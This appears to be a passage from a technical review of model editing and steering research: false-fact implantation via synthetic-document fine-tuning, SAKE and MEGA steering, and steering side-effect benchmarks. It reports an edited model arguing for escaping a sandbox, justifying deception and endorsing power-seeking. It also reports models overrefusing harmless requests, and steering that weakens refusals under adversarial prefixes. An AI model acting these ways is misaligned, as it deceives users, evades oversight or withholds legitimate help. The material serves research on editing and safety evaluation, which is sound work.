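The number of validated persona hypotheses had a standard deviation of 12 across runs. But the pipeline doesn't always find differences. When Pope and colleagues applied it to a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it validated none of the 135 persona hypotheses.

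### Statistically reliable but hard to see

The correction for multiple tests is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) × q

where M is the number of hypotheses and q is the tolerated share of false discoveries. All hypotheses up to that point pass. With M = 135 and q = 0.05, the 41st smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.015. On average, the procedure keeps false discoveries to at most 5% of the hypotheses that pass, or about two in 41.

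Even a slight difference can pass this test. Each hypothesis received 200 scores, so chance gives the AUC a standard error of about 1/√(3 × 200) = 0.041. An AUC of about 0.59 is enough to pass, and the lowest passing AUC averaged 0.586. An AUC of 0.626 means the judge ranks the original model's answer above the edited model's 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is probably a little high, because Pope and colleagues calculated it on the same answers they used to select the hypotheses. The AUC of 0.571 on other topics does not have this problem.

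The number of validated hypotheses also depends on the judge. Averaged over the three prompt sets, it was 29 with Qwen3-Next, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with a small Gemini model.

### Drift towards Albania, and towards harm

GPT-5 sorted the validated hypotheses into themes. The edited model often turned a prompt into a questionnaire, with rating scales or diagnostic labels. It also strayed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. In one group of BOLD prompts about actors, it described the actors as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims. It more readily justified harm or deception and endorsed the pursuit of power. It also repeated and contradicted itself more often.

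The table shows five of the persona hypotheses, with the change in the probability of agreement in percentage points.

| Trait in the prompts | What the edited model did more often | Change in agreement | AUC, same trait | AUC, other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Wrote in a clinical tone, with diagnoses and named scales | −0.5 | 0.729 | 0.607 |
| Extraversion | Labeled the user and added survey questions | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.596 |
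| Maximizing impact on the world | Endorsed spending all resources on ambitious goals | −0.6 | 0.595 | 0.557 |
| Escaping a sandbox | Described confinement as imprisonment and argued for escape | −1.1 | 0.584 | 0.492 |
| Doing wrong for good outcomes | Treated deception and broken promises as useful tools | −1.7 | 0.583 | 0.523 |

The evidence for a change in tone is much stronger than for a change in ethics. The last three hypotheses barely passed, and the one about escaping a sandbox did no better than chance on other traits. Each hypothesis also combines several differences, so a judge could recognize the edited model by its religious asides or survey questions without using the part about deception. Pope and colleagues warn that a validated hypothesis needn't be accurate in every clause, and they didn't test the themes separately.

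They suggest that the political drift is spillover from the edits, since Tirana was one of the new answers, and that the questionnaires come from the question format of zsRE. On ethics, they say only that editing may have unintended effects on alignment. The pipeline can't test these causal hypotheses because it only compares two finished models. The drift also only partly matches the edits, as none of the ten mentions Belarus.

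Repeating the experiment with ten edits that name other places, such as Peru and Kenya, would test the first idea. If the content of the edits causes the drift, the edited model should start to mention Peru. A second comparison could add random noise of the same size to the weights, as Anand did. If the noisy model also justifies harm more often, the likelier cause is general damage, which can make a model's text less coherent in many ways.

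## The same fact implanted by weight editing, fine-tuning and steering

The editing methods covered so far mostly change a few of the model's weight matrices. A researcher can also implant a fact by training the model on many documents that mention it, or by steering the model's activations whenever the fact comes up. All three approaches target a fact, so questions about paraphrases, consequences and neighboring subjects can test each of them without adaptation.

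### Training on invented documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 (70B) using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), AlphaEdit, or synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF). They wrote each fact as a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. The description settles some of the questions that a bare triple leaves open. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law could specify whether Earth's year is still the same length.

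The 24 false facts fall into four groups, from most to least plausible:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- "egregious" errors, such as the inverse cube law of gravity

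SDF takes three steps.

1. A language model plans, writes and revises about 40,000 documents that assume the fact is true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Each is about 500 tokens long.
2. The researchers put the same short marker in front of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
3. They train the model to predict the text of the documents and web pages, but not the marker.

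For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts, and Slocum and colleagues kept the most effective one for each fact. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence claims and made each claim a separate edit.

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, and they measure it in three ways.

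Some tests check whether the model uses the implanted fact in tasks several steps removed from it. One false fact is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For that fact, the model writes code for a smart oven, describes safety rules for commercial kitchens, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. A second model judges whether each answer better fits the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous answers don't count.

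Three tests measure how well an implanted false fact resists challenge. In the first, the system prompt tells the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In the second, the model has to find the error in a text that assumes the false fact. In the third, another model argues against the fact for four turns.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model represents implanted facts like real knowledge by using truth probes, which are simple classifiers that label a statement true or false from the model's activations. They trained one on ordinary facts, then checked whether it labeled the implanted claim true and the real fact false. They also trained a stricter, "adversarial" probe on Llama 3.1 (8B) to pick out implanted falsehoods. For this probe, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They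 trained it on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the last. They included true implanted facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing recent training on synthetic text.

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use several steps away | High, except for egregious facts | Low | High, except for egregious facts |
| Resistance to challenge | Falls sharply | Low | High, weaker for egregious facts |
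| Standard truth probe | Implanted claim mostly looks true | Lower | Implanted claim mostly looks true |
| Adversarial probe | Detects most falsehoods | Detects most falsehoods | Misses the most plausible ones |

System prompts and SDF did about equally well on the first test, so a test of consequences alone wouldn't separate them. They differed when the models were challenged. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, by 52% to 48%. When the system prompt warned of false training, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed. The model with only a system prompt and the AlphaEdit model both gave the real result, that voters had rejected it.

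More reasoning didn't weaken the facts implanted by SDF. Slocum and colleagues used SDF on Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason at length, and prompted it to examine its own knowledge critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false and the true version in at most 10% of cases. A search tool that returned a full description of the truth had a much larger effect. But search results supporting the false version moved the original model about as far for most kinds of fact, so this test mainly shows how readily models follow a supplied document.

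Resistance also depends on the form of the question. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The adversarial probe detected all the technical and egregious errors, but missed every event dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe might be detecting some quirk of the synthetic documents, so detection doesn't prove that the model treats the claim as false.

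A fact propagates further when the documents used to teach it are more varied. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but performance on the more distant consequences fell. Training on paraphrases of a single description may therefore produce a good efficacy score with little propagation, much as a weight edit does.

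A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to get a similar effect from a prompt. It fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents, each preceded by a system prompt containing the relevant fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the facts held up less well than with ordinary SDF when another speaker pushed back over several turns. The new method used 200 to 500 documents per fact and ordinary SDF used 10,000, so the amount of training may explain part of the gap.

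### Why AlphaEdit did badly

AlphaEdit's results are weak evidence about weight editing in general, because these facts don't fit the method's format, which needs a short subject and object. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short enough, but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "2022 Kansas abortion" identifies it, but the key that AlphaEdit computes at the subject's last token then also reflects all the words before it, so the edit depends on the wording as much as on the amendment. Slocum and colleagues made many differently worded edits for each claim, but this didn't consistently improve the results.

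The edits often implanted one detail of the story without the rest. A model can therefore score low under challenge because the fact was never properly implanted, rather than because the challenge changed its answers. The study's clearest comparison is between SDF and the system prompt on plausible facts, where both methods succeed on direct questions.

### What deeper implantation costs in locality

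Models trained only on the synthetic documents brought up the implanted topic where the original model wouldn't have. One false fact was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous support at the US drug regulator. When a user asked how to write moving committee scenes in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model made up a character who was reviewing the Relyvrio results and whose sister had died of ALS.

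Mixing in web pages reduced these mentions, and the marker reduced them further. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learns to bring up the topic after the marker, which never appears in normal use. Neither measure reduced the depth of the implanted fact much, but the final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

Other remedies had bigger drawbacks. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 strongly reduced the mentions but also weakened the implanted fact. A KL penalty that held the model close to its original output on web text worked less well than the marker, even at very high strength. After plain SDF, the average difference between the trained and original models' activations on unrelated web text also pointed to the implanted topic.

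These tests count any mention of the topic, true or false. They would not detect a change in a model that, after learning the false fact about cakes, also gave a higher oven temperature for roast chicken. A neighborhood test for SDF could ask for the usual oven temperatures for other foods and compare the answers with the original model's.

### New words in unrelated contexts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues measured this kind of spillover for single short texts in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). One text claims that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. A model trained on it also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this *priming*.

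Their dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 texts built around 12 keywords, three each for colors, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for a keyword range from plain true statements to randomly ordered words. During ordinary training, Sun and colleagues put one text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, tested the model, and started again with the next text. If w is the keyword, c the text before it, and t a test prompt on the same theme, the two scores are

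memorization = P′(w | c) / P(w | c)

priming = average over t of P′(w | t) / P(w | t)

with P and P′ the probabilities before and after training. Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 after "The color of sand typically is" and from 0.01 to 0.02 on a second prompt. The ratios are 100 and 2, so the priming score is 51, although the word is still unlikely in both places. A high score therefore shows a large relative change, and doesn't by itself show that the model will produce the word.

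The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in the text before training, P(w | c). Priming was clear when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce it, even with 20 training steps between them. Priming was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about a different theme, such as jobs after a text about colors. The keyword's probability predicted priming much less well when the text was put in the prompt and the weights were left unchanged.

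CounterFact, an editing benchmark, deliberately uses new answers to which the model assigns low probability. If the pattern extends to such edits, fine-tuning on them should cause more spillover than fine-tuning on plausible corrections, and locality scores on CounterFact would overstate the spillover from ordinary updates. Sun and colleagues found that priming correlates with existing locality measures, but they didn't test this prediction.

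One of the two ways they reduced priming was to rewrite a surprising text with intermediate steps, so that the keyword was less unexpected when it appeared. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Simple rewordings helped less, which supports the idea that surprise itself causes some of the priming.

The second method discards the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, it cut median priming by 96% while leaving memorization largely intact, and the results for Gemma and Llama were similar. Sun and colleagues don't know why it works. The memorization and priming scores rose together during training only in PaLM 2, so the larger change needed to memorize an unlikely word may not explain priming in the other models.

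### Steering a fact with SAKE

A steering method needs to detect when the fact it implants is relevant. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) does this using a large set of prompts for each edit.

To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, SAKE would first have a language model write about 100 paraphrases of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", each ending just before the answer. For tests of propagation, the language model also writes 10 to 50 prompts about consequences, such as the country the tower is in. SAKE then runs the unedited model on every prompt twice. The first run uses the prompt alone and produces the *source* activations. The second run adds an instruction before the prompt to make the model give the new answer, such as a request to repeat a sentence ending in "Rome", and produces the *target* activations. In effect, SAKE records how an in-context edit changes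 the activations, then reproduces that change without the extra text.

Ordinary steering would add the difference between the two averages. SAKE uses a linear map that also matches how the activations are spread out:

m(h) = Ah + b

A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

b = μₜ − Aμₛ

Here μₛ and μₜ are the means of the source and target activations, and Σₛ and Σₜ are their covariance matrices. If each activation is a single number, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. For example, if the source has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, then A = 2 and b = 6. The map moves an activation of 3 to 12, while adding only the difference in means would move it to 11. On GPT-2 XL, the full map raised the paraphrase score from 35.5% to 84.9%.

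SAKE applies the map to the final layer's activation at the last token, but only if the new prompt is close enough to the prompts for that edit. Writing e(x) for the embedding of the prompt and ē for the center of the edit's prompts, it intervenes when

‖e(x) − ē‖ < ε

If the distance is above ε, the model runs exactly as it did before the edit. A larger ε applies the edit to more paraphrases, but also to more prompts about other things.

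### SAKE against ROME and MEMIT

Scialanga and colleagues used 2,000 CounterFact edits and the popular subset of RippleEdits. They included ActAdd, which adds a fixed vector computed from two contrasting prompts, and gave it the same distance check. CI and CII are the two compositionality criteria, SA is subject aliasing and RS is relation specificity. All scores are percentages, with the first three columns from CounterFact and the rest from RippleEdits.

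| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | CI | CII | SA | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 38.6 | 16.7 | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| | MEMIT | 60.0 | 36.6 | 67.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| | ActAdd | 85.0 | 29.8 | 82.8 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 42.1 | 50.7 |
| | SAKE | 97.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | ROME | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.5 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 47.7 | 29.9 |
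| | MEMIT | 74.4 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 42.4 | 24.5 |
| | ActAdd | 90.1 | 33.7 | 81.5 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 |
| | SAKE | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 | 56.9 |

SAKE beat ROME on paraphrases and on all four RippleEdits criteria, but on LLaMA-2 its specificity was eight points lower than ROME's. The MEMIT rows are not a fair comparison because MEMIT made all its edits in one model, which had to hold them all at once, while the other methods made each edit on a fresh copy.

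SAKE learns from a hundred or more prompts per edit, while ROME learns from one. To test whether the extra prompts explain SAKE's lead, Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT ten consequence prompts along with each edit. MEMIT still scored below ROME on both compositionality criteria. This is only a partial test, because Dong and colleagues had found that MEMIT handles several edits to one subject poorly. SAKE also can't handle reversed relations, such as naming Prince when asked for Carminowe's sibling, and the comparison omits RippleEdits' logical generalization questions.

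The largest gap came from prompts that cast doubt on the new answer. Some rejected the new answer and asked the model to think again, and others asserted the old one. Models edited with SAKE still gave the new answer in 92.0% to 98.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% to 33.3% for ROME. This doesn't make a steered fact as deeply implanted as one from SDF, because SAKE changes the last activation just before the model chooses a word and so can override the effect of the objection on earlier layers. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the model had to answer the arguments at length.

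### Using finished edits to choose where to steer

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked inside models after an edit to decide where to steer. For each attention and feed-forward component, they measured how much adding its output raises the log-probability of an answer y:

C(y) = log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

Here h is the model's state just before the component and c is the component's output. They compared C before and after edits made by fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and in-context editing. With all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the promotion of the new answer. Attention and feed-forward components both suppressed the old one. Holmov and colleagues also found raised attention in the layers after an edit.

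Their method, MEGA, keeps the distance check and fits maps like SAKE's for a range of layers, at the point where attention output joins the rest of the signal. They tested it on 120 edits from each dataset and reran the older methods on the same edits, this time applying MEMIT's edits one at a time too. "CF" means CounterFact, "RE" means RippleEdits, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | CF efficacy | CF paraphrase | CF specificity | RE efficacy | RE CI | RE CII | RE SA | RE RS |
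|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 97 | 9 | 80 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 52 |
| | ROME | 100 | 80 | 86 | 96 | 22 | 0 | 53 | 27 |
| | MEMIT | 81 | 45 | 99 | 55 | 24 | 0 | 22 | 38 |
| | SAKE | 99 | 85 | 83 | 45 | 60 | 35 | 70 | 38 |
| | MEGA | 99 | 93 | 87 | 80 | 28 | 45 | 64 | 32 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | Fine-tuning | 45 | 43 | 44 | 48 | 5 | 2 | 24 | 53 |
| | ROME | 100 | 81 | 91 | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 |
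| | MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 94 | 98 | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 |
| | SAKE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 47 | 13 | 24 | 63 | 48 |
| | MEGA | 99 | 91 | 89 | 82 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 33 |

With single edits, MEMIT's efficacy on LLaMA-2 was 100%, compared with 74% in the SAKE study. MEGA had the best paraphrase scores on both models. Its lead may be a little inflated, because Cao and colleagues chose the best range of layers using the same 120 edits.

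The evidence that the internal analysis found the right layers is mixed. Steering only the early layers of GPT-2 XL failed, and so did steering only the feed-forward output. But steering layers 31 to 47 worked as well on CounterFact as steering the chosen range of 15 to 40; both averaged 0.958. SAKE, which steers only the last layer, scored slightly lower, at 0.93. Late steering seems to be enough on this dataset, whether or not it follows the pattern of a weight edit.

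The new RippleEdits results cast doubt on SAKE's earlier lead. Scialanga and colleagues' table for that benchmark doesn't report efficacy, the share of edits that work on the direct question, and in the rerun SAKE's efficacy was below half. On LLaMA-2, SAKE scored 13% on the first compositionality criterion, compared with 44% in the original study. The two studies selected different edits and used different models to write the prompts, and SAKE may be sensitive to both choices.

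### Which scores can be compared

In the CounterFact rerun on LLaMA-2, ROME, MEMIT, SAKE and MEGA all succeeded on 98% to 100% of edits, so they can be compared at nearly equal efficacy. Specificity was 91% to 94% for the weight editors (ROME and MEMIT) and 84% to 89% for the steering methods (SAKE and MEGA), while MEGA led on paraphrases by 8 to 10 points. Fine-tuning can be compared this way only on GPT-2 XL, where it had 97% efficacy but a paraphrase score of 9%. Only a single feed-forward layer was fine-tuned, so this result is weak evidence about SDF, which neither steering study tested.

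Specificity measures different things for weight editing and steering. A weight edit is always present, so the score shows how far it interferes with other facts. A steered edit applies only when a prompt passes the distance check, so the score mostly shows how often the check makes a mistake. In a sweep of eight MEGA variants on LLaMA-2, efficacy ranged from 0% to 99%, but specificity was 88.8% every time. The scores can still be compared as a description of what a user would see. Prompts that mention the edited subject, such as the same-subject questions in RippleEdits, would be a harder test of the check. On those questions, MEGA scored 33% on LLaMA-2 and ROME scored 53%.

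The RippleEdits scores in the rerun can't be compared at equal efficacy, because ROME succeeded on 96% to 99% of the edits, MEGA on about 80% and SAKE on less than half. Averaging efficacy with the other columns, as Cao and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. One feed-forward variant on GPT-2 XL succeeded on only 5% of the edits, yet its average was 0.42, slightly above ROME's 0.40. It also scored 100% on subject aliasing. An alias question has the same answer as the direct one, so that score should be impossible if efficacy and aliasing were measured with the same rules and questions.

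It would be fairer to compare the methods only on edits that all of them made successfully. For GPT-2 XL, the number of edits that succeeded with all three of ROME, MEGA and SAKE must be between 25 and 54 out of 120, which is too few to detect small differences in propagation. Running all 885 edits in the popular subset would leave several times as many edits to compare.

Tests of whether the fact survives challenge, and whether the model represents it as it does true facts, are harder to apply to all three methods. The doubt prompts take one turn and check for one answer, whereas a debate requires the model to defend the fact in its own words, so each method would have to be tested with both. A truth probe works for weight editing and SDF, but one that reads a middle layer would miss SAKE's effect entirely, because SAKE acts only on the last layer.

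## Steering tested against chosen control behaviors

SAKE and MEGA steer a model towards a new fact, but most steering changes a disposition, such as how readily a model refuses requests. A disposition has no neighboring subjects to ask about, so the tester has to choose the control behaviors. Goyal and Daumé (2026) chose them for two uses of steering in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, citing the specificity tests of Meng and colleagues as a precedent.

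### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts.

- *General specificity*: the steered model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity*: behaviors closely related to the target stay the same.
- *Robust specificity*: those control behaviors also stay the same on unfamiliar inputs, including inputs written to mislead the model.

Goyal and Daumé's main example is overrefusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models also refuse some harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering should make the model answer these harmless requests. The control behavior is refusing requests that really are harmful. To test robustness, they prefix the same harmful requests with adversarial text designed to get a model to answer what it would normally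 refuse. Like the neighborhood prompts that mention the edited fact, these prefixed requests test locality under harder conditions.

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included a test of fluency or general ability, but only one fully tested a control behavior, and another did so in part. None tested robust specificity.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) set out four requirements for a good evaluation. It should use open-ended answers, consider the model's probabilities as well as its words, allow comparisons between behaviors, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. These requirements cover whether steering works, but not what it should leave unchanged. They also tested one side effect, and found that steering Llama 2 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had almost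 no effect on its preference for true statements.

### Five methods and two training sets

Four of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested add a vector to the activations. They differ in how they find it.

- *DiffMean* is the usual difference between the average activations on wanted and unwanted examples.
- *LinearProbe* trains a classifier to separate the two groups and uses its weights as the vector.
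- *SSV* (supervised steering vector) trains the vector to make the wanted answers more probable.
- *ReFT-r1* combines the goals of LinearProbe and SSV.

The fifth method, *PartialOR*, removes a direction instead of adding one. It starts with v_f, the direction from ordinary harmless requests to the lookalikes, and v_t, the direction from ordinary harmless requests to harmful ones. If v_t has length 1, partial orthogonalization gives

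v = v_f − λ(v_t · v_f)v_t

where λ controls how much of the overlap to subtract. Suppose v_t = (1, 0), v_f = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1. Then v = (0, 0.8), which points in the direction (0, 1). Removing that direction from the activation (5, 3) leaves (5, 0), so the part along v_t, which marks real harm, is unchanged.

Goyal and Daumé trained the other four methods with and without explicit controls. Without the controls, the wanted examples were helpful answers to harmless requests, and the unwanted examples were refusals of lookalikes. With the controls, they added refusals of harmful requests to the wanted examples. Each method used 256 training examples and 100 validation examples.

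The researchers chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with lookalikes and compliance with harmful requests on the validation examples. If they used this rule in both settings, the control behavior influenced the results even when it was absent from the training examples.

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Safety is 1 minus the harm score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. The robustness test paired each of 25 adversarial texts with each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 prompts.

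### Safe on plain requests, less safe on adversarial ones

The table gives the results for Llama-8B with explicit controls. The first row shows the unsteered model's scores, and the other rows show changes from those scores. The hard lookalikes come from a dataset that Goyal and Daumé didn't use for training, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | Lookalikes answered | Hard lookalikes answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, adversarial text |
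|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| DiffMean | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| LinearProbe | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.32 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| SSV | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.21 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| PartialOR | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Most methods barely changed the model's general abilities. Goyal and Daumé report no statistically significant change in ability on this model. But SSV lowered the MMLU score by 8 points, which is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples of 500 questions, so the model may have lost some knowledge.

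Safety on plain harmful requests changed by +0.01 to −0.10, so most of these methods would have passed a test that used only those requests. Under adversarial text, safety fell by 0.19 to 0.30 from a baseline of 0.55, a relative loss of 35 to 55%.

The other models showed the same pattern. Each range covers all five methods.

| Model | Unsteered safety, plain | Change | Unsteered safety, adversarial | Change |
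|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety under adversarial text fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. SSV on Qwen had the smallest loss, 0.05, but it hardly reduced overrefusal and cut the MMLU score from 62% to 33%.

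Methods that reduced overrefusal more also tended to lose more robustness. On Llama-8B, the rank correlation between the gain on lookalikes and the loss under adversarial text was 0.9, though this was based on only five methods. The relationship was weak on Llama-3B, where LinearProbe had the second-largest gain and the smallest loss.

Explicit controls made little difference for DiffMean, LinearProbe and ReFT-r1 on Llama-8B, where the average loss under adversarial text was 0.27 with or without them. They reduced the loss for SSV on all four models but also made it less effective, and as with fact edits, less spillover is not an improvement if the intervention no longer works. On Llama-8B, SSV without explicit controls increased compliance with hard lookalikes by 0.32 and reduced robustness by 0.32. With them, compliance fell by 0.21 and robustness fell by 0.19.

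### Following a document, even an irrelevant one

The second use of steering makes a model follow a supplied text that contradicts its memory. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 US college basketball championship. Arkansas won, but the altered text says Duke did, and the steered model should answer "Duke". The control behavior is answering "Arkansas" when there is no text. In the robustness test, the text says that Kentucky won in 1996, and the model should still answer "Arkansas".

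All figures in the table are shares of correct answers, with explicit controls in training. The changes cover all five methods.

| Model | Altered text: unsteered, change | No text: unsteered, change | Irrelevant text: unsteered, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.35, +0.17 to +0.22 | 0.49, −0.06 to +0.03 | 0.46, −0.25 to −0.21 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.55, +0.21 to +0.27 | 0.42, −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.25, −0.24 to −0.17 |
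| Llama-3B | 0.52, +0.08 to +0.15 | 0.32, −0.07 to 0.00 | 0.22, −0.18 to −0.14 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.55, +0.08 to +0.14 | 0.18, −0.04 to +0.02 | 0.14, −0.13 to −0.10 |

The smaller changes in the last column are in some ways the worst, because they left the models with almost no correct answers. Gemma-2B's score fell by at most 0.13, but it started at only 0.14. Qwen's score with ReFT-r1 fell from 0.25 to 0.01.

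The training examples help explain this failure. Some paired a question with a relevant text and others gave the question alone, but none included an irrelevant text. A vector that encodes "use whatever the text says" would therefore fit them as well as one that encodes "use the text if it answers the question". Adding irrelevant texts to the control examples would show whether steering can learn the difference.

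### Why refusals give way

To explain the overrefusal results, Goyal and Daumé reduced the models' activations for different kinds of request to two dimensions and plotted them. Harmful requests with adversarial text in front lay close to harmless ones. Steering moves activations in the direction that makes the model comply, so it also makes the model more likely to answer these harmful requests.

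An invented example shows how the same shift can be harmless in one test and harmful in another. Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 0. A plain harmful request scores 6, and the same request with adversarial text scores 1. If steering lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 4, but answers the adversarial one, which now scores −1.

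If this account is right, the test on plain requests missed a change that was already there, because it records only whether the model's reply is harmful, not how close the model came to giving a harmful one. Measuring the probability of a refusal could reveal the change without adversarial text. Goyal and Daumé analyzed only generated replies and left probabilities to future work.

The plots don't prove the explanation, and the SSV results on Llama-8B don't fit it well. If SSV simply pushed the model towards compliance, the model should have refused fewer of the hard lookalikes. It refused more of them, yet its safety under adversarial text still fell. SSV may have disturbed the model's handling of refusals more generally.

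Comparing steering vectors with other vectors would help separate the two explanations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares them with vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that change unrelated output by the same amount. If similar control vectors also weakened refusals under adversarial text, the direction of the steering would matter less than its size.

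Training or tuning the steering on adversarial prompts might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new attacks. Another method, *STR* (2026), trains the steering to preserve other behaviors the user specifies. As with MEND, its protection may not extend beyond what the training examples cover.

### AxBench and its missing control behaviors

Goyal and Daumé compared steering only with the unsteered model, so their results don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning would have done less damage. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had compared all three on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model has to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model then gives three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic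 mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any score gets 0. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning.

AxBench has no control behaviors. A model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge could become worse at arithmetic or answer harmful requests more often without losing any points. Its task also makes specificity hard to define, because the model is supposed to mention the concept even where it doesn't belong.

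AxBench's ranking of methods is also open to dispute. The paper found that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features, steered poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labeled examples to choose the features and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA.

### SteerScope's eleven side effects

SteerScope extends this comparison to a much wider set of side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *The Mirage of Model Editing*) uses SteerScope to test 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. It measures efficacy with AxBench's concept score, which ranges from 0 to 2.

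The side-effect tests cover relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, compliance with exact instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues combine the results in three steps.

1. For each measure, calculate how much worse the steered model does than the unsteered one. An improvement counts as a negative number.
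2. Divide by the length of the measure's scale, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest.
3. Average the eleven results with equal weights.

composite = (1/11) Σⱼ dⱼ, where dⱼ = (score before − score after) / scale length

The subtraction is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. Suppose fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4, knowledge falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and nothing else changes. The composite is then (0.20 + 0.05)/11 = 0.023.

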